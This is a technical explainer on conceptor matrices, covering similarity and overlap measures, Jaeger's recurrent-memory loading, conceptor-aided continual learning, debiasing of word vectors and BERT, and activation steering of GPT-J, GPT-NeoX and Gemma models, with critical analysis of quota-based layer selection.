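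This case is normal in language models. Two sets of 200 activation vectors in 2,048 dimensions span at most 200 dimensions each. Unless the sets share vectors or have some other exact dependence, their spans almost always meet only at the origin, and AND is the zero matrix. The formula with C⁻¹ and B⁻¹ cannot be used directly because neither inverse exists. A program can replace the zero eigenvalues with a small number δ, but the result then depends heavily on δ. For the two lines one degree apart, AND has a mass of about 0.73 with δ = 0.001 and about 0.007 with δ = 0.000001. A nonzero AND from so few vectors may therefore reflect a numerical setting more than the activations.

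The shortfall m_A + m_B − m_(A∨B) uses OR to estimate how much the two sets share. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the sets are orthogonal. For the two nearby lines, it is 0.85. Computing it doesn't require inverting R or Q, so it is a sounder estimate of sharing than the mass of AND, although it still depends on the aperture.

### Jaeger's similarity measure

Jaeger's measure of similarity between conceptors A and B simplifies to

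sim(A, B) = tr(AB)/(‖A‖‖B‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a vector of d² numbers. It ranges from 0, for sets in orthogonal subspaces, to 1, for conceptors that are equal up to a scaling factor. If each set lies along a single direction, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between those directions.

Jaeger first tried the same formula on the raw correlation matrices. In his network, the responses to a sine wave and to a five-step pattern had a similarity of about 0.6, although the neurons' activity looked plainly different. Conceptors at α = 10 and α = 10,000 separated the two kinds of pattern much more clearly. Jaeger preferred them because they agreed better with intuition, which is a reasonable basis for choosing a descriptive measure but weaker evidence than a test on a task.

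The similarity between raw matrices can be misleading when one shared direction has far more energy than the others. In a constructed example, two sets share one direction with energy 100, and each has ten further directions of its own with energy 1. The raw similarity is 0.999 because the shared direction dominates both matrices. At α = 10 the conceptor similarity is 0.093, close to the fraction of each set's directions that are shared, which is one in eleven. If the mean is left in R, a shared average vector could act as that common direction.

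The similarity between raw matrices can also understate how much two sets overlap. Sets A and B overlap only in directions where at least one of them is weak, so their raw matrices have a similarity of 0.002, while their conceptors at α = 1 have a similarity of 0.085.

The conceptor similarity therefore depends on the aperture α. In the case with eleven directions per set, it falls from 0.996 at α = 0.1 to 0.28 at α = 1 and 0.093 at α = 10. At very small apertures, conceptors are nearly proportional to the raw matrices, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing the raw matrices. At very large apertures, the conceptors of any two sets that span the whole layer approach the identity matrix, so their similarity approaches 1. The similarity is also lower when one set uses more directions than the other. If one set fully uses 10 directions and another fully uses those 10 plus 30 more,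 the similarity is only 0.5.

### Containment

When one set's directions lie inside another's, an ordering is more informative than a similarity. Jaeger uses the Löwner order, in which A ≤ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently,

vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every direction v.

At a shared aperture, A ≤ B holds exactly when the set B was computed from has at least as much energy in every direction as the set A was computed from. Jaeger then treats B as more abstract than A, as "animal" is more abstract than "dog". He proves that A ≤ B holds exactly when A ∨ C = B for some conceptor C, and also exactly when B ∧ C = A for some conceptor C, so OR moves up the order and AND moves down it.

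If B contains A, then A's mass is no greater than B's, but the converse is false. In the opening example, A and B have equal masses, and neither contains the other.

However, a broad failure type may not contain its own subtypes. Suppose half the answers labelled as invented facts contain invented dates, and those answers have energy 1 in a direction that the other half never uses. The average energy in that direction over the whole class is then 0.5. At α = 1, the subtype has a weight of 0.5 there and the class only 0.333, so the class does not contain its subtype. The OR of several conceptors does contain each of them, because OR adds their correlation matrices, whereas pooling the answers averages them. If the subtype makes up a share p of the class, dividing the class's aperture by √p restores the containment.

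Exact containment also fails easily with few samples. If B is computed from 200 vectors and A's data include even one vector outside their span, then A has energy in a direction where B has none, so A ≤ B is false. For most pairs of failure sets, neither A ≤ B nor B ≤ A will hold, even if the sets are two random halves of a single failure type. The order is useful for reasoning about what merging does, but it is usually too strict as a test on recorded activations.

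### Principal angles

The most common comparison in recent work on language models keeps the k strongest directions of each set, without the soft weights, and measures the angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. *JIVEAdapter* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a model for several tasks, gives the standard method of computing these angles, which Björck and Golub published in 1973. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

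*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a small example with two planes in three dimensions. One plane spans the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other spans (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). They meet along a common line like the covers of an open book. UᵀV has singular values 1 and 1/2, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The mean squared cosine is

overlap = (1/k)‖UᵀV‖² = (1/k) Σ cos²θ_i,

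which is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for the two planes. Orthogonal subspaces score 0 and identical ones 1. If P and Q are now the projections onto the two subspaces, the overlap equals tr(PQ)/k. Jaeger's similarity gives the same number when both conceptors are exact projections of rank k.

Published overlap measures differ in two ways that change the score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts, averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.75 for the two planes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) allows subspaces of different sizes and divides by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. This score measures the degree of containment, but it does not account for how strongly each set uses its directions.

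The choice of k, the number of leading directions compared, can decide the result. For sets A and B, the overlap is 0 with two leading directions and 0.667 with three. If every set strongly uses the same direction, the overlap is also at least 1/k. In the Gemma models, where concept masses differ by less than one per cent, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found an overlap of only about 0.19 between the ten leading directions for sentiment and for political leaning. Since their R includes the mean, one direction common to all text could account for about 0.1 of that overlap.

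*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such shared structure can raise the overlap between subspaces. It compares the subspaces for several categories of refused request, such as harmful or copyright-related ones, using two directions per category. The raw overlaps were high. Removing the two directions most closely related to the model's decision to refuse or comply left overlaps that ranged from low to high. The categories had looked alike largely because all of them involved that decision. Failure types could look alike for a similar reason, which is a reason to remove what a failure shares with correct answers before comparing types.

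Sharma and colleagues also projected each category's subspace out of the activations and measured the effect on the other categories. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. Removing one category's subspace often affected another category far more than the reverse. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

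### Scores for unrelated sets

Unrelated subspaces rarely score exactly zero. Averaged over all orientations, the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space is (k/d)I, so two random subspaces of dimension k have an average overlap of k/d. This random level is 0.005 for ten directions in 2,048 dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a random level of 0.00078 for four directions in 5,120 dimensions. Its measured overlap of 0.513 between persona subspaces from unrelated domains is 657 times that level. Averages of unsquared cosines have a much higher random level, about 0.05 instead of 0.004 for 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* estimates its random level from 1,000 random pairs.

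The same averaging gives a random level for Jaeger's similarity. In the table, N_A and N_B are the numbers of vectors in the two sets.

| Measure | Question | Orthogonal sets | Identical sets | Random orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of AND | How much lies in directions that both sets span exactly? | 0 | Between m/2 and m | 0 if N_A + N_B ≤ d |
| Conceptor similarity | Do the sets use the same directions in the same proportions? | 0 | 1 | m_A m_B/(d‖A‖‖B‖) on average |
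| Containment, A ≤ B | Does B have at least as much energy as A in every direction? | No | Yes | No if N_B < d |
| Mean squared cosine | How close are the subspaces of the k leading directions? | 0 | 1 | k/d on average |

Activations from a single model are likely to share some directions whatever the text, so their similarity will probably exceed that of randomly oriented sets. Two samples of the same failure type are also unlikely to have a similarity of 1. For example, if a failure type spread its activations evenly over 2,048 dimensions, two samples of 200 vectors would have a conceptor similarity of only about 0.098 at a large aperture, the same as two randomly oriented sets of that size. A more realistic upper reference is the similarity between two random halves of one failure type, provided the halves are as large as the sets in the main comparison.

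## From recurrent memory to the layers of deep networks, 2014 to 2024

The quota was first used to measure how much room a network had left. In the four-pattern experiment, Jaeger needed all the patterns available when he recomputed the weights. His 2014 report also describes how to add patterns one at a time without damaging the earlier ones, using a single conceptor to track the space they occupy. By 2024, other researchers were computing conceptors from the layers of language models trained without conceptors, so calling a direction "in use" had become a weaker claim.

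### Filling one recurrent network

Jaeger calls the space of a network's possible states its memory space. Each stored pattern has a conceptor. The OR of these conceptors, A, describes the part of this space that the patterns occupy, and its complement, F = I − A, describes the part still free.

During recall the network gets no input, so this method uses a matrix D to compute, from the network's current state, the contribution the input would have made. For every stored pattern, D x(n − 1) should be close to W_in p(n), where x(n − 1) is the network's state just before step n, W_in holds the input weights, and p(n) is the pattern at step n. Adding a pattern takes four steps.

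1. Drive the original network with the new pattern, collect the states x(n), and compute their conceptor C.
2. Compute F = I − A from the patterns loaded so far.
3. Find the matrix D_new that minimises the average of ‖W_in p(n) − D x(n − 1) − D_new F x(n − 1)‖², with a penalty on large entries.
4. Replace D with D + D_new, and A with A ∨ C.

D_new only has to supply the part of the input that D does not already supply, so a pattern that resembles earlier ones requires little change. If A is close to a projection, F removes the old patterns' directions from the data for step 3. The regression then gives D_new almost no weight along those directions, so the old patterns remain stored. A second regression of the same form updates the weights that turn the network's state into an output.

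The quota of A is 0 for an empty network. As it approaches 1, F approaches 0 and no room is left for the next pattern. The increase in quota from A to A ∨ C is how much room the new pattern takes, and one can calculate it after step 1, before changing any weights.

Deleting a pattern is harder. Jaeger points out that D does not record which pattern uses which direction, so removing one pattern damages any others that share its directions.

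He tested the procedure on a network of 100 neurons with 16 patterns, each repeating after 3 to 15 steps. At the aperture he used, α = 1,000, a pattern with a period of ten steps normally has ten directions with weights close to 1, so it adds about 0.10 to the quota. The fifth, sixth and seventh patterns were copies of the first three, and loading them barely changed the quota. The network was almost full by the sixteenth pattern and reproduced that pattern poorly. The mean normalised root-mean-square error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.078, compared with 0.063 when he stored all 16 patterns together.

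A second simulation used 16 mixtures of two sine waves, all from one family, at α = 1.5. The first four brought the quota to 0.52, and the other twelve added only 0.26. If each of the twelve had added as much as the first four did on average, the network would have been full by the eighth pattern. Jaeger interpreted this to mean that the network had already learned to oscillate in such mixtures in general and had to learn only what was specific to each new one. The mean error was 0.136, close to the 0.131 for storing all the mixtures at once.

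The quota measures used space less exactly at such a small aperture. OR raises soft weights even when the two conceptors are identical, so loading the same pattern again would increase the quota. Sixteen copies of one pattern would raise a weight from 0.1 to 0.64. This inflates the later increases, so the last twelve mixtures probably needed even less new space than 0.26 suggests, which supports Jaeger's interpretation.

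*Using Conceptors to Manage Neural Long-Term Memories for Temporal Patterns* (Jaeger, 2017, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) later proposed conceptors as a mechanism for storing many temporal patterns in one recurrent network.

### One conceptor per layer

A feedforward network passes activations from one layer to the next without loops. Training it on a new task usually ruins its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. He and Jaeger adapted the loading procedure to such networks in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (2017). They presented the method at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation* (2018).

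The method keeps a separate A for the input layer and for each hidden layer. Ordinary backpropagation changes the weight matrix W between two layers by a multiple of gbᵀ. Here b is the activation vector of the earlier layer, with a constant 1 appended, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the summed inputs of the later layer. He and Jaeger's rule is

W ← W − η[g(Fb)ᵀ + 2λ(W − W_old)],

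where F = I − A comes from the earlier layer, W_old is the weight matrix at the end of the previous task, η is the learning rate, and λ sets a penalty on the total change. After each task, they run a batch of its data through the network, compute a conceptor at each layer, and merge it into that layer's A by OR.

W starts each new task at W_old, and the gradient part of every update has F as its right-hand factor, so the accumulated change has the form MF for some matrix M. If A gives weight γ to the direction of an old activation vector x, the layer's response to x changes by MFx = (1 − γ)Mx. At γ = 0.99, this is one per cent of what the change would be without F. Hidden layers are less protected than this figure suggests, because small changes in earlier layers also alter their inputs.

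He and Jaeger tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. In the disjoint version, a network with 800 hidden neurons learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and was then tested on all ten. At α = 9, its accuracy averaged 94.91 per cent over ten runs. They cite published results for two other methods against forgetting, 94.12 per cent for Incremental Moment Matching and 52.72 per cent for Elastic Weight Consolidation, both from networks with an extra hidden layer.

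In the permuted version, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned ten tasks in sequence, each with its own fixed shuffle of the pixels applied to all the images. At α = 4, average accuracy after the tenth task was 95.2 per cent. The paper also tests Elastic Weight Consolidation on these tasks, but cautions that the settings used for it may have been far from the best.

They tracked the quota of the input layer and the hidden layer separately. In the input layer, the second permuted task raised the quota by 0.1 and the tenth by only 0.03. Shuffling the pixels reorders the coordinates but does not change the eigenvalues of R, so each task would have the same input quota if the network learned it first. Later tasks added less because the space was filling up, so they were more likely to overlap with earlier ones. Jaeger attributed a similar slowdown with the sine mixtures to structure that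 the patterns shared. A small increase in quota can therefore mean either that a new set resembles the old ones or only that little space is left.

He and Jaeger used the similarity measure for conceptors to compare the difficulty of the two tests. The similarity was about 0.3 between the original images and a shuffled version, and about 0.95 between the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. They argue that the disjoint test is harder for their method because so little of the second set lies outside the directions of the first. The nearly equal accuracies on the two tests are not evidence against this argument, because the network for the disjoint test had eight times as many hidden neurons.

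### Negated conceptors in word vectors and BERT

In language processing, researchers first used conceptors to filter word vectors, which give every word one fixed list of numbers and have no layers. In *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), Liu, Ungar and Sedoc multiplied the vectors by I − C, the matrix that marked free space in the memory work, to weaken the directions that C weights most.

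*Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018), by the same three researchers, applied this filter to sentence representations. Conceptors computed from individual word vectors usually worked better than those computed from vectors averaged over each sentence. Adding vectors for very common words from a fixed list improved the results further. The results therefore already depended on which vectors went into R, before the researchers had any layers to compare.

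Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) used negated conceptors to reduce social bias. They collected vectors for words that refer to men or women, computed a conceptor from them, and removed its directions. The method worked on several kinds of word vectors and on ELMo, an early language model, but was much less reliable on BERT, a transformer released in 2018. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) argues that the choice of words caused the weaker results on BERT. Negation reduced measured bias in BERT and several GPT models when the researchers used other word lists and averaged the pieces of each split word into one vector.

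Yifei and colleagues measured bias with SEAT, a test that compares how close sentences about a topic such as occupations are to sentences containing male words and to sentences containing female words. A score of 0 means no measured difference. They averaged the absolute scores of six gender tests. The average was 0.620 for BERT's last layer, and their best setting lowered it to 0.311.

The conceptor depended heavily on the text that supplied the vectors. With word vectors from the Brown Corpus, a collection of formal writing in 15 genres, the last layer scored 0.358. With vectors from Reddit discussions and the same word lists, it scored 0.523.

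The way they combined the lists mattered too. They had 22 common gender words, 388 rarer ones and 7,578 first names. Taking the OR of three separate conceptors gave the score of 0.358 on the Brown Corpus, while pooling all the words into one list gave 0.396. Pooling lets the list with the most vectors dominate R, whereas OR gives the three lists equal weight. (The published pseudocode omits the division by the number of vectors. Without it, both routes would lead to the same matrix, so the experiments probably did divide.)

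Yifei and colleagues were also the first to test conceptors at different layers of BERT. In one version, they filtered the output of a single layer with a conceptor from that layer. In the other, called conceptor-intervened BERT, they placed a conceptor after every layer, so that each layer received filtered activations from the one before. The table gives the average scores for selected layers, all with BERT's original weights. Layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer.

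| Layer | BERT | Filter on this layer only | Filter after every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.249 | 0.771 |
| 7 | 0.572 | 0.156 | 0.530 |
| 9 | 0.786 | 0.354 | 0.397 |
| 12 | 0.620 | 0.311 | 0.336 |

Without a filter, the score jumped after layer 0 and then rose and fell with no clear trend. Filtering a single layer lowered the score whichever layer was chosen, by between 0.34 and 0.58 at layers 1 to 9 and by about 0.3 at the last three. The gender directions might be easier to isolate in the middle of the network, but the difference might also come from the scale of the activations, because Yifei and colleagues used α = 1 at every layer and the filter therefore removes more where activations are larger. They also chose the word lists and the corpus based on their performance at the last layer.

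At each of this model's twelve layers, filtering after every layer did worse than a single filter, and at layers 3 and 4 it left more measured bias than there was to begin with. The researchers suspect that the successive filters overlap, removing again what earlier ones had removed. The conceptors also came from an unmodified BERT, so after the first filter, the activations no longer matched those the later conceptors described. In a much smaller version of BERT, filtering after every layer beat the single filter at each layer, so neither result holds for transformers in general.

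Further training with the filters in place brought the last layer's score to 0.280, below the single filter's 0.311. But the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, fell from 77.74 to 76.71, whereas the single filter raised it to 79.51. The bias also gradually returned as training continued. One explanation Yifei and colleagues offer is that the model relearned it.

Low SEAT scores are fairly weak evidence that the bias has gone because, as Yifei and colleagues note, the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence. They also tested how well the model worked out which person a pronoun referred to. With the single filter, the performance gap between male and female pronouns fell from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but the gap between sentences that fit job stereotypes and sentences that break them rose from 11.2 to 27.0.

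### Steering GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* began as a bachelor's thesis by Joris Postmus, which Jaeger and Steven Abreu supervised. Postmus and Abreu returned to the original use of the matrix, multiplying a network's state by C to push it towards a pattern, but the state was now a transformer's residual stream. They worked with two models that were already old in 2024, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers, d = 4,096) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters).

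The patterns were simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. For each task, they wrote 100 prompts, each with nine worked examples and a tenth to complete, and kept the activation vector at the last token. They computed a conceptor from these 100 vectors at each layer. They then gave the model a single word without examples and replaced its activation vector h at one layer with βCh, where β restores some of the length that C removes. They compared this with adding a multiple of the average of the 100 vectors to h.

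*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* reports the best result of each method over all layers and settings. In GPT-J, addition reached 20.5 per cent accuracy on opposites and 32.0 per cent on capitals, while conceptors reached 52.1 and 81.6 per cent. Much of the gap on capitals came from the mean activation of general text. After Postmus and Abreu subtracted it, addition reached 63.9 per cent on capitals and conceptors 85.3. They tried 24 combinations of settings per layer for conceptors and eight for addition without this subtraction, which favours conceptors slightly but is hardly enough to explain gaps of this size.

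In GPT-J, conceptors usually worked best at layers 12 to 14, though the past tense task peaked at layers 14 to 17 and capitalising a word worked well from layer 9 to layer 19. In GPT-NeoX, performance on every task was at or near its maximum at layer 15, about a third of the way through the model. The best layers had similar numbers in the two models but were at different relative depths. The addition method also peaked at layers 12 to 14 in GPT-J and did best at layers 12 to 16 in GPT-NeoX, so the best layers probably depend more on the models and tasks than on conceptors.

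The layers where accuracy peaks are not necessarily the layers where a task uses the most directions. Accuracy doesn't measure the number of directions, and steering at a late layer can fail even if the conceptor describes the activations there well, because too few layers remain to turn the change into an answer.

The best aperture for steering may be a poor choice for counting. In GPT-J, α = 0.05 gave the best steering on every task at that task's best layer. At that aperture, a direction needs an energy of 400 to get a weight of one half, which is 40,000 times the threshold at α = 10, the setting Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used to compare concepts. A conceptor that steers well can therefore have a much smaller mass than one computed from the same vectors at α = 10.

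### Reserved and observed directions

In the work on recurrent memory, the learning rule reserved a direction by keeping later weight changes out of it. BERT, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX learned without such a rule, although researchers compute their conceptors the same way. When one of these conceptors gives a direction a large weight, it shows only that the activations for a particular set of text had a lot of energy along that direction.

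In Jaeger's network, a quota near 1 meant that the next pattern would fail. But a pretrained model with a quota of 0.9 for one kind of text may handle every other kind well using the same directions. Quotas for different sets can count the same directions, so a larger quota for invented facts than for contradictions would not mean that more of the layer is reserved for inventing, and correct answers might use most of those directions too.

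Even in the memory work, Jaeger warns against imagining that each pattern has its own compartment. The states of a new pattern normally overlap with the directions reserved for older ones, and the network uses those shared directions when it reproduces the new pattern. Only the changes to the weights have to stay within the free space.

The debiasing and steering experiments go beyond observation by changing activations and measuring the effect. But they test a whole conceptor at once. A conceptor with a mass of 50 might steer a model well because of only five of its directions.

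## Eigenvalue mass across the layers of language models in 2026

To steer a pretrained model, people usually choose a layer by training a probe at every layer on labelled examples and taking the one where the probe scores best. In May 2026 Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues proposed a method that takes fewer resources: compute a conceptor at each layer from 200 sentences about a concept, then look for the layers with the highest quota. If this works, the quota does more than count directions, because it also shows where in the network a concept is easiest to read.

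The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and three concepts, which were sentiment, political leaning and depression. Each concept has two poles, such as positive and negative for sentiment, and 100 sentence pairs with one sentence from each pole. For each concept, all 200 activation vectors went into one correlation matrix per layer, with α = 10.

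### Quota and probe accuracy

At each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on a separate public dataset and measured its AUC on a held-out part. They then computed the Pearson correlation r between the quotas and the AUCs across layers. They did the same with explained variance, here the share of the energy in the ten strongest directions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives 26 layers for Gemma-2-2B and 42 for Gemma-2-9B, so each correlation for the Gemma models uses a few dozen points at most.

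Each cell of the table gives r for the quota, then r for explained variance.

| Dataset for the probes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.08 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.04 |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.17 |
| Hyperpartisan News (politics) | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.08 |
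| Reddit Depression | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.50 | 0.96 / −0.01 |
| Clinical Depression | 0.15 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.30 |

The evidence for the quota is strongest on Qwen, where explained variance is nearly useless and the quota reaches 0.84 or more on five of the six datasets. The quota also does better on all six datasets in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, explained variance does better on four, including politics, where it reaches 0.95 and the quota 0.71. The probe data does not overlap with the sentences used to compute the conceptors, so overfitting to those sentences cannot explain the agreement.

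Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute the failures on Clinical Depression to probes whose performance hardly varies between layers, with AUCs from about 0.60 to 0.64. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AUCs on Reddit Depression also span a narrow range, from about 0.96 to 0.99, and the quota still correlates with them at 0.85 or more. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, since the clinical test set has about 42,000 posts. If the posts were independent, the standard error of each AUC would be roughly 0.003.

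The quotas come from the 200 sentences, so they are the same for both depression datasets. The clinical probes must therefore do well at different layers from the Reddit ones. On Qwen, the two datasets' AUCs correlate with the quotas at 0.96 and 0.07, so they can correlate with each other at no more than about 0.35. The datasets also differ in what they label. Reddit Depression marks posts taken from depression forums, which a probe can recognise by topic, while Clinical Depression labels the user, so many of a labelled user's posts may have nothing to do with depression.

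Politics has a similar mismatch. The sentence pairs contrast left and right, but the Hyperpartisan News labels separate hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones. The quota still correlates well with the probes, which supports its generality but weakens the idea that it measures how well a layer represents one particular contrast.

### Pooled poles and overlapping concepts

Earlier steering methods often add the difference between the mean activations of the two poles, Δ = v₊ − v₋. The May study measured what share of Δ lies within the ten strongest directions of a set:

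capture = ‖VVᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where the columns of V are those ten directions. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the pooled sentences captured at least 95 per cent of Δ, whereas either pole alone captured about 10 per cent. Depression gave much the same result on Gemma. The gap was smaller for political leaning, and on Qwen the pooled sentences captured less, though still more than single poles did.

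Some of this gap follows from the algebra. With equally many sentences from each pole,

R = ½(Σ₊ + Σ₋) + μμᵀ + ¼ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices within the poles and μ is the overall mean. Pooling adds energy along Δ itself, and a single pole's R has no such term. The 95 per cent does show that the difference between the poles is large enough to rank among the ten strongest directions, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

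If the added vector Δ is an eigenvector of a conceptor C, multiplying by C only rescales an activation's existing component along Δ, whereas adding Δ changes the activation even when that component is zero. It therefore doesn't follow that a conceptor can achieve any effect that addition can, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that it can.

The same formula raises a harder problem for the quota, because its term ¼ΔΔᵀ has rank 1 and so adds at most one to the mass. A probe that separates the poles relies largely on Δ, yet Δ accounts for at most one of nearly 200 counted directions. If the quota tracks the probes' accuracy at rates like 0.9, this must be due mostly to the other directions, or to something that changes them all at once.

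Subspace overlap distinguishes the concepts more clearly. The researchers measured it as the mean squared cosine between two concepts' ten strongest directions, and found about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. All three values are far above the random level, and their order was the same in all three models. Sentiment and depression both involve emotional tone, so their higher overlap makes sense. The two poles of a single concept overlapped by about 0.50 to 0.67, although shared subject matter within the sentence pairs may have contributed.

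They also tested whether overlap determines how conceptors combine, using 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. One answer matched both concepts, two matched one each, and one was neutral. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose overlap is about 0.50, AND raised the probability of the answer matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. For sentiment and political leaning, it raised that probability from 0.26 to 0.32. The researchers hold that AND works only when concepts overlap, but the two gains are about equal. However, the model did not choose the answer matching both sentiment and politics more often, which supports their view. Combining one conceptor with the NOT of another gave a clearer result. Combining the abortion conceptor with the negated LGBTQ conceptor raised the probability of the answer matching only abortion from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the answer matching only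 LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22.

### Layer profiles and steering

The quota peaked at layers 3 to 10 for sentiment and at layers 15 to 24 for political leaning. These layer numbers appear to be for Gemma-2-2B. Both peaks coincided with the layers where conceptor steering had its largest advantage over additive steering. This is the most direct evidence that the quota helps to choose a layer for steering, though the study only describes the peaks in words and doesn't plot the quota at each layer.

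The researchers steered the model by replacing an activation h with βCh or with the mixture (1 − β)h + βCh. Automatic classifiers scored the model's answers with and without steering. The win ratio is the share of prompts on which the steered answer scored higher on the target concept. In Gemma-2-2B, conceptors had win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 in most layers, while addition and the difference of means mostly stayed between 0.50 and 0.62.

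These are the best results at each layer from 63 settings for conceptors and four for each additive method, all tested on 50 prompts. A method with no effect would average about 0.5, but by chance the best of 63 independent tries would reach roughly 0.66 and the best of four 0.57. On 500 new prompts, conceptors kept a clear lead for sentiment (0.68 against 0.56) and small leads for political leaning (0.53 against 0.50) and depression (0.54 against 0.50). The layer profiles use only the 50 prompts, so the match between quota and steering could also be partly due to chance.

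Conceptors broke the model's output less often than addition or the difference of means, at least when mixed with the original activation. The researchers counted a setting as degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal. By this measure, 13 per cent of mixed settings were degenerate, compared with 58 per cent for addition and 30 per cent for the difference of means. Full replacement steered more strongly, but 38 per cent of its settings were degenerate.

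Even a reliable guide to choosing a layer may improve little on picking one near the middle. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes for three concepts, including sentiment, across the layers of a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The layer its researchers had used scored within 0.006 AUC of the best layer in every case. The choice of layer can matter more for steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tried every layer when steering models towards analogies, and the best one was layer 9 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B but layer 2 in the base version. Comparing a guide with probe results therefore does not fully test how well it picks layers for steering.

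### Masses near the ceiling

With 200 sentences, no mass can exceed 200. The table shows the masses averaged over layers, with the quota in brackets.

| Model and width d | Sentiment | Political leaning | Depression | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 | 196.4 (0.0852) | 197.3 (0.0856) | 197.8 (0.0859) | 200 (0.0868) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3,584 | 197.7 (0.0552) | 197.9 (0.0552) | 198.3 (0.0553) | 200 (0.0558) |
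| Qwen-2.5-3B, 2,048 | 188.7 (0.0921) | 191.5 (0.0935) | 193.8 (0.0946) | 200 (0.0977) |

In Gemma-2-2B, the quotas of sentiment and depression differ by 0.0006. A high correlation is still possible, because Pearson's r ignores the size of the variation, and a list that moves by one per cent can follow another list perfectly. What the variation measures is another matter. When every direction has far more energy than the threshold α⁻²,

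mass ≈ N − α⁻² Σ 1/σ_j,

with the sum running over the N nonzero eigenvalues. The reciprocals are largest for the weakest directions, so a mass close to its ceiling mainly reflects how much energy the faintest directions have. These are the directions least likely to carry a concept that a probe finds easily.

The identical ranking in all three models is weak evidence about the concepts' complexity, because the same sentences were used for all three. The depression pairs are varied by design, since they cover the symptom areas of a standard questionnaire (apart from suicidal thoughts). A varied set of sentences about a simple concept might well score higher than a uniform set about a complex one.

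### Growth of activations with depth

A change in the size of the activations could affect all the directions at once, since longer vectors raise the eigenvalue mass even if the activation cloud keeps its shape.

Activations usually grow with depth, at a rate that depends on where a model applies layer normalisation. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common designs. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each component, so each component adds a similar amount and the variance of the activations should grow roughly linearly. In models that normalise only the input, the variance can grow exponentially, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) puts the Qwen-2.5 family in this group.

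The growth in Gemma can be steeper than linear. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the average vector length in a 46-layer Gemma rises from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last, with only one large drop. For Gemma-2-2B itself, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth of about 7.7 per cent per layer over part of the network. At that rate, vector length would increase about 6 times over all 26 layers, and energy about 40 times.

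In a made-up example that shows the effect of growth alone, a model has six layers, and 200 sentences give eigenvalues c, c/2, c/3 and so on down to c/200 at every layer. Only c changes from layer to layer. The last column contains invented AUCs that rise early and then level off.

| Layer | c | Mass at α = 10 | Invented AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 109.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 153.1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 10 | 182.2 | 0.94 |
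| 4 | 30 | 193.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 100 | 198.0 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 300 | 199.3 | 0.94 |

The correlation between mass and AUC is 0.99, although the activations use the same directions in the same proportions throughout. Explained variance stays at 50 per cent, so it cannot correlate with anything. Sentences about gardening whose activations grew in the same way would produce the same masses and therefore the same correlation with the sentiment probes.

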